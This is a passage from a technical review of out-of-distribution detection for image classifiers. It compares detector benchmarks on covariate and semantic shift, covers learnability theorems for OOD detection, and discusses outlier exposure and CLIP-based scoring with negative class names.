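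One of their benchmarks uses a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The ID test images include 10,000 digits from MNIST, 9,298 from USPS (another handwriting dataset), and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN. The unfamiliar images include typeface characters from notMNIST and clothing from Fashion-MNIST. SEM in the table is their own score.

| Score | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, only MNIST counts as ID | AUROC, USPS and SVHN count too |
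| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | notMNIST | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| ODIN | notMNIST | 89.9% | 29.0% |
| SEM | notMNIST | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Softmax | Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| ODIN | Fashion-MNIST | 99.7% | 38.5% |
| SEM | Fashion-MNIST | 95.0% | 80.2% |

ODIN did badly on notMNIST even though Yang, Zhou and Liu had tuned it on 1,000 notMNIST images.

The altered digits make up 78% of the ID test images, so they largely determine the second column. If the AUROC pools all the ID images, maximum softmax probability must have ranked an altered digit above a typeface character only about 17% of the time. That is a bad result if the classifier labels the altered digits correctly. But a small network trained only on MNIST probably misclassifies many house numbers, and a detector meant to catch errors should reject those images.

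Another of their results doesn't depend on this. They built a score from the average and spread of the values in each channel of the network's first layer. These statistics mostly reflect style. With only MNIST counted as ID, the score had an AUROC of 99.8% against notMNIST and 99.9% against clothing. A detector can therefore get a nearly perfect result on these standard tests without using what the images show.

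SEM tries to remove the influence of style. Let $x$ be the features from the end of the network, $x_n$ the first-layer style statistics and $x_s$ the part of the features that depends only on the class. If $x_s$ and $x_n$ are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, so

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Yang, Zhou and Liu estimate both densities on the right-hand side with mixtures of normal distributions. The subtraction helped little on the two datasets in the table, raising the average AUROC from 87.3% for $p(x)$ alone to 88.5%. It helped more with photographs and textures, where the average rose from 60.8% to 69.7%.

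Subtracting the style can also make detection worse, because an image in a very strange style has a very low $p(x_n)$, which raises its score. In one test, the ID images were chest X-rays, including some from hospitals that had not supplied training data. SEM separated them from CT scans with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 11.3% for maximum softmax probability. But against CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, SEM's AUROC was only 52.5%, compared with 77.1% for the Mahalanobis score.

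### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

A digit classifier is a simple case, and notMNIST differs from MNIST in more than its classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took the 31,807 images in ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K because it was collected the same way as ImageNet-1K, so the images should differ from those in ImageNet-1K in little except class.

After removing ambiguous groups of classes, they still had 5,074 candidates. Checking each one against all 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so they kept only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent in WordNet with a known class. The sisters of the microwave, for example, include the coffee maker and the oven. This left 13,831 pairs to compare by hand. Because only sister classes were kept, the new classes are fairly close relatives of the known ones.

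They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Four of the detectors need a short explanation:

- Maximum cosine uses the angle between the feature vector and each class's weights, and ignores the vector's length.
- ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy.
- ASH-B sets most feature values to zero and gives the rest a common value.
- ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

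The columns below differ only in their ID images, and the unfamiliar images always come from ImageNet-OOD. The renditions are art, toys, tattoos and similar depictions of 200 known classes (ImageNet-R), and the corrupted images are ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other damage (ImageNet-C).

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
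| Softmax | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

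On ordinary photographs, no detector beat maximum softmax probability by as much as one point. When known classes appeared as sketches or renditions, every AUROC was below 50%, so the detectors usually gave a photograph of a new class a higher score than a sketch or rendition of a known class. Maximum softmax probability came closest to 50%.

Newer detectors had looked much better on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source: ViM beat the maximum softmax probability baseline by 4.3 points, and ASH-B beat it by 5.5. Yang and colleagues found that, among the images on which the detectors disagreed most with the baseline, ViM tended to reject those that look like textures and ASH-B tended to reject those containing text. Both kinds seemed to be more common in OpenImage-O. This probably explains part of the lost advantage, but the different classes in OpenImage-O may also contribute.

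### Rejecting images that the classifier got right

A low score for a sketch can be correct, since a classifier like the ResNet50 that Averly and Chao tested misclassifies most sketches.

Yang and colleagues therefore also looked only at images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many of these correct images it rejected too:

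| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

This is better evidence than the AUROCs that detectors respond to appearance itself, because the classifier classified these images correctly. The energy score and maximum softmax probability rejected nearly the same share of ordinary photographs, but the energy score rejected 19 percentage points more of the renditions.

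The table also qualifies Yang and colleagues' conclusion that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Five of the seven detectors rejected a smaller share of the correctly classified renditions than of the new-class images, for which the rejection rate was set at 75%. Those five therefore responded more to a new class than to a new style when the classifier still labelled the image correctly. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors rejected a larger share of the renditions than of the new-class images. Those two and ViM also rejected a larger share of the corrupted photographs than of the new-class images.

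### Equal distances and a zoomed ostrich

Renditions may be easier to detect only because they are farther from the training images. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured distance with a separate ResNet-50, trained without labels on PASS, a collection of photographs meant to replace ImageNet. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, then fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each dataset.

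At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct were better at detecting renditions than new classes. For energy, the line for renditions started at an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.874, and the line for new classes started between 0.755 and 0.779. For maximum softmax probability, the two ranges overlapped.

This comparison assumes that the distance measures both shifts on the same scale, which is doubtful. MoCo-v2 trains the network to produce similar features for differently coloured, cropped and blurred copies of the same image. The distance may therefore understate changes in style, so a rendition and a new object at the same distance need not be equally large shifts.

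Yang and colleagues also give the example of an ostrich photograph, which a ResNet-50 recognised with nearly 100% confidence. Three newer detectors, energy, ViM and ReAct, scored it higher than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in on the bird, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, which was higher than its confidence on 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. But the photograph's energy score was now higher than that of only 83.7% of the new-class images, and its ViM and ReAct scores were higher than those of only about 61%. A single example can't show how common such drops are, but these are surprisingly large for such a small change.

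### Detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50 networks. They expected AUROCs of about 0.5 if the detectors responded only to what a network had learned, because random weights contain no information from a training set.

When the detectors used an untrained network, they could not reliably tell ImageNet-OOD photographs from ImageNet-1K photographs, which is good evidence that the two sets are similar in basic appearance. But the detectors tended to flag blurred photographs as OOD, and they gave noisy photographs and renditions higher scores than ordinary photographs. These results show that blur and noise change even an untrained network's output.

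The experiment is less informative about trained networks. Untrained networks made renditions look more familiar than ordinary photographs, but trained networks made them look less familiar. Training must therefore have reversed the effect of the built-in bias, so the bias can't explain why detectors on trained networks reject renditions.

### Measuring both shifts by degree

Long and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that semantic shift is the main influence on most detectors. Their graded benchmark, IS-OOD, measures semantic shift in one half of CLIP's feature vector and covariate shift in the other.

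They learned how to split the vector from text, because it is easy to change the subject or the style of a sentence separately. They multiply each vector by a matrix $W$, chosen to be nearly orthogonal so that it rotates the vector without losing information, and then cut the result into a semantic half and a covariate half. Take "a photo of a dog" as the standard text $T$, "a sketch of a dog" as the text with a new style $T^{c}$, and "a photo of a cat" as the text with a new subject $T^{s}$. To train the semantic half, they minimise

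$$L_{\text{sem}} = \text{dist}(T_{\text{sem}}, T^{c}_{\text{sem}}) - \text{dist}(T_{\text{sem}}, T^{s}_{\text{sem}}) + \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. This brings the two dogs together and pushes the cat away. The loss for the covariate half does the reverse, bringing the two photos together and pushing the sketch away.

Since CLIP matches texts with images, Long and colleagues applied the same matrix to images. To check the split, they used each half to classify ImageNet-1K images. They got 67.5% right with the semantic half, close to the 70.1% with the full vector, and 7.3% with the covariate half. Guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right, so the covariate half still contains some information about the subject.

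To reduce noise, they measured each image's distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image instead of the nearest. The eight levels of each shift form a grid of 64 cells, and the number of images per cell varies widely. The cell with the least semantic and least covariate shift has 472,201 images, while the cell with the least semantic and most covariate shift has none. They left out cells with too few images.

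With a ResNet-50 classifier, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. GradNorm and RankFeat were the exceptions. RankFeat removes the strongest component from a network's features before computing the logits. Long and colleagues suggest that both methods rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture, but didn't test this.

They also generated 320,000 artificial images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass, because ImageNet-21K contains few drastic style changes. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each additional level of shift. DICE keeps only the most influential weights of the last layer.

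| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Softmax | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
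| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

The lowest and highest semantic levels are seven steps apart, so maximum softmax probability gained about 39 points between them. By the same calculation, the nearest-neighbour score gained 46 points, the Mahalanobis score 25 and RankFeat 6.

On ImageNet-21K, a moderate change in appearance made new objects slightly harder to detect. Long and colleagues think the change made it harder for the network to extract the features that would have shown the objects were new. On the generated images, the change in appearance made new objects easier to detect for five of the eight detectors, because the styles were extreme enough to look unfamiliar themselves.

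### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies differ mainly in which images they count as ID. Yang and colleagues test whether a detector ranks an altered image of a known class as more ID than an ordinary image of a new class. Long and colleagues treat every cell of their grid as OOD and compare it with ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs, so a detector gets no credit for accepting a sketch of a dog as ID.

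Both results can hold for the same detector. Suppose it gives ordinary photographs of known classes an average score of 10, photographs of slightly new things 9, photographs of very new things 6, and sketches of known classes 5. The AUROC rises with semantic shift, as Long and colleagues found, but the detector still ranks most sketches of known classes below photographs of new things, as Yang and colleagues found.

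The studies also cover different ranges of appearance. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, while Yang and colleagues used sketches, origami and severe corruption. When Long and colleagues added drastic styles, their results moved towards those of Yang and colleagues. For the Mahalanobis score, one level of covariate shift then mattered slightly more than one level of semantic shift.

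However, the size of a level is arbitrary. Long and colleagues chose the intervals to spread the images reasonably, so one step of style isn't necessarily equal to one step of subject. Wider style intervals would have given larger slopes for style. Their claim that semantic shift matters most therefore applies to the variation found in ImageNet-21K, and doesn't establish that detectors are more sensitive to semantic shift in general. Yang and colleagues used a distance that doesn't require choosing levels, but it combines subject and style in a single number.

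The benchmarks also cover different subjects. ImageNet-OOD includes only relatives of the known classes and excludes living things, while the graded benchmark includes both subspecies of known animals and objects unlike anything in the training set. ImageNet-21K also contains the ImageNet-1K classes, and Long and colleagues don't describe removing them. Images in the lowest semantic levels may therefore show known classes. If they do, an AUROC near 50% would be correct for those levels, and part of the rise of nearly 40% would come from the change from known classes to new ones.

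The studies agree fairly well where they can be compared directly. For maximum softmax probability, Long and colleagues report an AUROC of 79.5% on the subsets with larger semantic shifts, and Yang and colleagues report 79.2% on ImageNet-OOD with the same type of network. Both also found that drastic styles affect maximum softmax probability less than the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. This makes sense because a distance in feature space, unlike the softmax score, can grow in directions that don't affect the choice of class.

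### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to score altered images of known classes. Adaloglou and colleagues want detectors to be robust to these changes, and say that this robustness has been studied too little, including in detectors based on CLIP. Karmacharya and colleagues, writing in July 2026, instead count corrupted photographs and renditions as OOD when they test covariate shift. Rejecting every cartoon of a dog would therefore raise a detector's score on their benchmark but lower it on a full-spectrum benchmark.

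*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for rejecting some altered images, because changes range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. For instance, a slightly dark X-ray may be readable, while one with a metal plate over the lung may not be. That seems right, but a benchmark then has to specify which changes a detector should reject. The paper does this for its own tests and acknowledges that no general boundary exists.

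The pattern in which newer detectors gain most on images from other sources also appears in recent work. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a method called RAS. It ranks an image's features by size and replaces each value with the average value at that rank among training images, then computes the energy. These are the changes in AUROC compared with energy alone, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K:

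| Unfamiliar images | Change in AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | −0.80 |
| OpenImage-O | +3.12 |
| NINCO | +3.45 |
| Textures | +3.76 |
| iNaturalist plants | +4.79 |

SSB-hard is the only one of the five sets that comes from ImageNet-21K, and the only one on which RAS did worse than energy. With a smaller network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, RAS gained 0.50 points on SSB-hard and between 2.29 and 3.75 on the other four sets. Images of known classes in SSB-hard could shrink a gain, but they would not by themselves turn it into a loss. But the new classes in SSB-hard also closely resemble the known ones, so we can't tell from these results whether RAS responds to the source of an image or just needs new classes that differ more from the known ones.

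Guglielmo and Masana also found that results depend heavily on the network. ASH-S, a method related to ASH-B, had an average AUROC of 89.7% with a ResNet-50 but 22.7% with a vision transformer, because it works properly only when features can't be negative. All 13 networks in Yang and colleagues' main comparison were convolutional, so their ranking of detectors may not hold for transformers.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a formula that helps explain why altered ID images are so damaging. If the scores of ID and OOD images follow normal distributions with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$, then

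$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}} + 1.645\,\sigma_{\text{in}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

Suppose the mean ID and OOD scores are 3 apart and both standard deviations are 1. FPR95 is then about 9%. If sketches and blurred photographs double the standard deviation of the ID scores without changing their mean, the threshold has to drop and FPR95 rises to 61%.

Liu and colleagues try to make the score depend on an object's parts. Their detector uses a language model to list the parts of each known class, finds those parts in the image, and checks both what they look like and how they fit together. For example, a cup has a body and a handle like a basket's, but the handle is in the wrong place for a basket. They report that this reduced the false positive rate by about 55% on CUB, a benchmark of bird species. That figure measures how well the detector notices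 small differences between species, not whether it accepts a familiar bird in an unfamiliar style. In principle, the approach could also help with unfamiliar styles, because a sketch of a basket keeps the basket's parts and their arrangement. Other researchers adapt the detector to the images it receives in use, as in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026).

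## What must be assumed or added before the boundary can be learned?

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from in-distribution data, so each relies on an assumption about where new classes will appear. It may assume that they lie far from the training images, fall where the training distribution has low density, or make the classifier unsure. Learning theory helps to show why a detector needs such an assumption and which assumptions are strong enough to guarantee success.

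### Learning from one side of the boundary

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a training procedure given only ID examples can learn to detect OOD inputs. They call a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD, a domain. For example, handwritten digits could be paired with Latin letters in one domain and with Greek letters in another. The domain isn't known in advance, so the procedure has to work for every domain in a given set.

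The risk $R_D(h)$ of a detector $h$ in domain $D$ is its average loss on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. In the simplest case, this is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Detection is learnable if some procedure $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the set. Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ ID examples, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of detectors that the procedure can choose from, and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The detector doesn't have to become perfect. It only has to approach the best detector in $\mathcal{H}$, at a rate that holds for every domain.

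In ordinary supervised learning, the training set has examples from both sides of the boundary, and a guarantee like this holds for all distributions if $\mathcal{H}$ is not too complex. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the detectors in $\mathcal{H}$ can split into two groups in every possible way.

### If the two sets may overlap

Fang and colleagues prove that no procedure can learn detection over the set of all domains, unless $\mathcal{H}$ is so small that its detectors all accept the same inputs. This is because the best detector depends on something the training data don't contain. Overlap also causes some unavoidable errors, but the definition already allows for those.

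A circle may be a zero or the letter O. The detector should accept it if letters are rare, but reject it if nine characters in ten are letters, because a circle is then a zero only 22% of the time. The training digits look the same in both cases, so more of them won't help decide whether to accept or reject the circle.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable when the share of OOD inputs, $\alpha$, is unknown:

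$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The left side is the lowest risk that any single detector can achieve. The right side is the risk if one detector could handle the ID inputs and another the OOD inputs. A system that accepts every image and classifies every digit correctly has no ID risk, and one that rejects every image has no OOD risk, so the right side is zero. But if O and I look exactly like 0 and 1, and letters are as common as digits, the best single detector accepts O and I, which are 7.7% of the letters. The left side is then 3.8%, so the condition fails.

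Knowing $\alpha$ would settle what to do with the circle. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that when $\alpha$ is known in advance, detection can be learnable for some sets of domains with overlapping supports.

AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for it. Suppose the unfamiliar characters could be all Os or all Is. The best ranking against Os puts circles at the bottom, while the best ranking against Is puts plain strokes there, and each has an AUROC of 0.95. A detector trained on digits must use one ranking for both cases. If it ranks circles last and strokes second to last, its AUROC is 0.95 against Os but only 0.85 against Is. If it gives both shapes the same low score, its AUROC is 0.90 in each case.

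### If the two sets cannot overlap

Suppose none of the training digits is a zero with a slash through it. In one domain, some people slash their zeros, and the OOD inputs are English letters. In another, nobody slashes zeros, and the OOD inputs include the Danish letter Ø. A slashed circle has only one meaning in each domain, so the in-distribution and OOD supports can be disjoint in both. The detector should accept a slashed circle in the first domain and reject it in the second, but the training images could have come from either.

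If slashed circles are rare among the digits, rejecting them does little harm. But the same uncertainty applies to nearly every new image, because handwriting almost never repeats exactly. Garov and Chaudhuri formalize this argument in a proof where each input is a single number.

In the starting domain, the ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the OOD inputs lie elsewhere. In each alternative domain, no ID inputs fall in a tiny gap somewhere in that interval, and every OOD input sits at one point $y$ inside the gap. If the gap covers a millionth of the interval, 60,000 ID training inputs from the starting domain have a 94% chance of all falling outside it, so the procedure usually has no data showing whether the gap exists.

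Let $\lambda$ be the procedure's highest expected risk in any of these domains. If it accepts $y$ with probability $p$, its risk in the domain with the gap is at least about $\alpha p$, so $p$ can't be more than about $\lambda/\alpha$. The approximation becomes exact as the gap shrinks. The gap could be anywhere, so the same limit applies to every point between 0 and 1, and on average the procedure accepts at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of the interval. In the starting domain, it therefore rejects at least $1 - \lambda/\alpha$ of the ID inputs, which gives

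$$\lambda \ge (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right), \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

When half the inputs are OOD, every procedure has an expected risk of at least 25% in some domain, no matter how much data it uses or how flexible its detectors are.

Fang and colleagues had already proved a narrower result for disjoint supports, which applies when $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and includes a detector that accepts infinitely many inputs. Their proof depends on $\mathcal{H}$ being limited, whereas Garov and Chaudhuri's allows any detector. Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work that detection is learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ is simple enough for supervised learning and always contains a detector that does well on ID and OOD inputs at once. In the counterexample,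 each detector accepts the whole interval except one point, so the VC dimension is only 1.

Garov and Chaudhuri also adapt the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result that no procedure learns well if every way of labelling the data is possible. If a random 2,000 of 3,000 shapes are digits and the rest are letters, then 1,000 training digits leave all 1,000 letters and at least 1,000 digits unseen. Nothing about the unseen shapes shows which are digits. Accepting them all as digits gets every letter wrong, for a risk of $\alpha$, and rejecting them all gets at least half the digits wrong, for a risk of at least $(1-\alpha)/2$. A larger training set doesn't help if the number of possible shapes can grow with it.

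These worst-case results show that every procedure fails in some domain, as if an opponent could choose the letters after studying the detector. Real letters weren't chosen that way, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case. The theorems therefore don't predict that a digit classifier will miss most letters, but they do imply that if it catches them, its success depends partly on facts about letters that the training digits could not guarantee.

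### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues find that fully connected networks of some size can learn detection over all domains where in-distribution and out-of-distribution data have disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. For example, there are $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels.

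But this guarantee has almost no practical value. If only finitely many images are possible, a detector could memorise the training digits and reject everything else. It would never accept a letter, and a large enough training set would contain nearly every image of a digit that people produce. However, handwriting so rarely repeats exactly that, with a training set of any realistic size, the detector would reject almost every new digit.

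Fang and colleagues get a more useful condition by assuming that only finitely many ID distributions are possible. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a property they call compatibility holds. Compatibility means that, for each ID distribution, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a detector that is nearly the best possible both on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. If the two domains above are the only ones, the slashed zero is no longer a problem, because one would eventually turn up in the training digits if anyone wrote them. The circle is still a problem, because no detector can both accept all the zeros and reject all the Os.

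Another of the paper's positive results assumes that ID and OOD inputs together fill a known region, with a density that stays between fixed positive limits everywhere. Any part of the region without ID data must contain OOD data, so the detector can safely reject inputs there. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect detector and isn't too complex. Images of letters and digits fill only a small part of pixel space, since most possible images look like random noise.

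Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition of learning. Uniform learning requires one training set size that is large enough for every domain. Non-uniform learning lets the procedure keep drawing examples until it has enough, as long as it always stops eventually. Their basic strategy is to consider every domain that could have produced the training data and accept only the inputs that are not OOD in any of them. These are their results:

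| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disjoint supports | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a bounded size |
| Disjoint supports, smooth ID or OOD density | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a bounded size |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
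| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

### Which of these do letters and digits meet?

If the in-distribution and OOD supports are more than τ apart, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training image without ever accepting an OOD input. But a Q can have an arbitrarily short tail, so no fixed distance separates the Qs from the 0s. Even a long tail changes a 0 less than a small sideways shift does.

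Even if a gap existed, the number of examples needed would be a problem. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that uniform learning is possible by dividing the space around the ID data into fewer than $(2\sqrt{n}R/\tau)^n$ cells, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $R$ is an upper bound on the distance between any two ID inputs. The training set must include an example from every cell that holds a noticeable share of the data. If $R$ is eight times $\tau$, the formula gives 512 cells in two dimensions, about a million in four, and about $10^{2079}$ in 784. These counts are upper limits, and real digits probably occupy a tiny fraction of the cells, but the theorem doesn't specify that fraction.

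Garov and Chaudhuri note that the gap may instead appear in the feature space of a suitably trained network. Most distance-based detectors rely on this, but the network has to keep the information that distinguishes the new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for separated supports, and conclude that detection is learnable when ID and OOD images clearly differ in both their labels and their style. This is plausible for telling photographs from digits. But the proof requires distance between the supports, which a difference in labels doesn't guarantee. Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question.

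The smoothness condition comes closer to how people write. A density $f$ is smooth in the required sense (Hölder continuous) if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le C \, \lVert x - x' \rVert^{\gamma}$$

for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. If the density of letters is zero at every digit, it can rise only gradually nearby, so few letters look almost exactly like digits. The detector can then accept a small neighbourhood around each training digit. If the density of digits is the smooth one, the detector can estimate it and accept only the regions where it is high enough.

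In the earlier example of the Q's tail, the density of tail lengths jumped at zero, and 5% of Qs had a tail shorter than half a pixel. If the density instead rises from zero in proportion to length, only 0.25% have a tail that short. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof works for something like the second case, even though the supports still touch at zero length, because it needs only that OOD inputs become sparse enough close to the digits. Most people draw a Q so that others can read it, so very short tails are probably rare. The proof doesn't help with O and 0, because the most common shapes for an O are also common for a zero.

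Digits clearly fail the convexity condition, because a convex set of images would also contain every pixel-by-pixel blend of two digits.

### Outlier exposure

Instead of assuming where new classes lie, engineers can show the network some examples. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c(x')$$

Here $x$ is an ID image with label $y$, $x'$ is an auxiliary image treated as an outlier, $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, and $\lambda$ now sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability for $x'$. If the auxiliary images come from the same distribution as the OOD test images, the problem is close to ordinary supervised learning, and the impossibility theorems no longer apply.

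*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tests outlier exposure at two scales. At the small scale, the familiar data were CIFAR-10 photographs, the auxiliary data were 300,000 random images, and the score was the maximum logit. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%, leaving little room for improvement. When the network trained on only six of CIFAR-10's classes and the other four were new, the AUROC rose from 92.5% to 96.3%, but on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it fell from 81.3% to 80.2%.

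The large-scale tests used ResNet-50 networks and two sources of auxiliary images. One was Places, the database of scenes, and the other was YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. These are the AUROCs for new classes:

| New classes | Standard training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-21K, easier | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-21K, harder | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
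| Bird species, harder | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Car models, harder | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft models, harder | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Scene images helped a little with other ImageNet classes and worsened all the other results. The web photographs worsened the results in every row, by up to 16 points, so using a bigger and more varied set of outliers did not prevent the harm. Random photographs contain little that would help a network tell one aircraft model from another. They may also do harm by showing known classes, as more than half of the images in the Places benchmark did, because outlier exposure would teach the network to be unsure about those classes.

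According to the paper, outlier exposure works when the auxiliary images resemble the OOD test images. In the small-scale tests, the nearest neighbours of the OOD images came from the auxiliary set, but this was not consistently true in the large-scale tests. Across datasets, detection got worse as the average distance from the OOD images to their nearest auxiliary images increased. A second measure, which compares the two sets as whole distributions, showed the same trend.

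These are correlations, but another experiment comes closer to testing the cause. It kept CIFAR-10 as the familiar data but replaced the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M, and the results changed. Bitterwolf and colleagues' digit classifier also fits the pattern. Outlier exposure with photographs, which don't look much like letters, helped it only modestly in detecting letters as outliers.

The paper also tests how well the detector and classifier work together, using a measure called outlier-aware accuracy. An accepted image counts as correct if the classifier labels it correctly, and a rejected image counts as correct if the classifier would have mislabelled it. With maximum softmax probability as the score, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over many thresholds was 0.661 for standard training and 0.623 for outlier exposure with YFCC15M. So outlier exposure also did worse on a measure that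 doesn't penalise a detector for accepting a sketch that the classifier labels correctly.

Outlier exposure assumes that someone can collect examples close to the new classes. This is realistic for a mail sorter, because its designers know that letters exist and can photograph some, but much less realistic for a hospital looking for a disease that nobody has described. The choice of examples also determines how the detector classifies ambiguous inputs. If the outliers include Ø, the detector learns to reject slashed circles, including any that were meant as zeros.

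### Comparing images with class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP supply information about new classes through words. CLIP turns an image into a vector $h$ and a class name into a vector $z$ of the same length, so that the vectors for matching images and names point in similar directions. The simplest detector, called maximum concept matching, compares an image with the names of the known classes, applies softmax to the similarities and uses the largest probability as the score.

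Other detectors also compare the image with names that stand for unknown classes. Adaloglou and colleagues write this type of score as

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{z \in Z_{\text{pos}}} e^{h \cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_{z \in Z_{\text{pos}}} e^{h \cdot z/\tau} + \sum_{z \in Z_{\text{neg}}} e^{h \cdot z/\tau}}$$

where $Z_{\text{pos}}$ holds the vectors of the known names, $Z_{\text{neg}}$ holds those of the unknown names, and τ is now a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

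Suppose the known names are "dog" and "cat", the unknown names are "seal" and "guitar", and τ is 0.01. A photograph of a seal has a similarity of 0.22 to "dog", 0.18 to "cat", 0.29 to "seal" and 0.15 to "guitar". Its score is about 0.001, so the detector rejects it. Without "seal" on the list, the score would be about 0.999, because the photograph is more similar to "dog" than to "guitar". Rejecting a new class therefore depends on having an unknown name that fits it better than any known name does.

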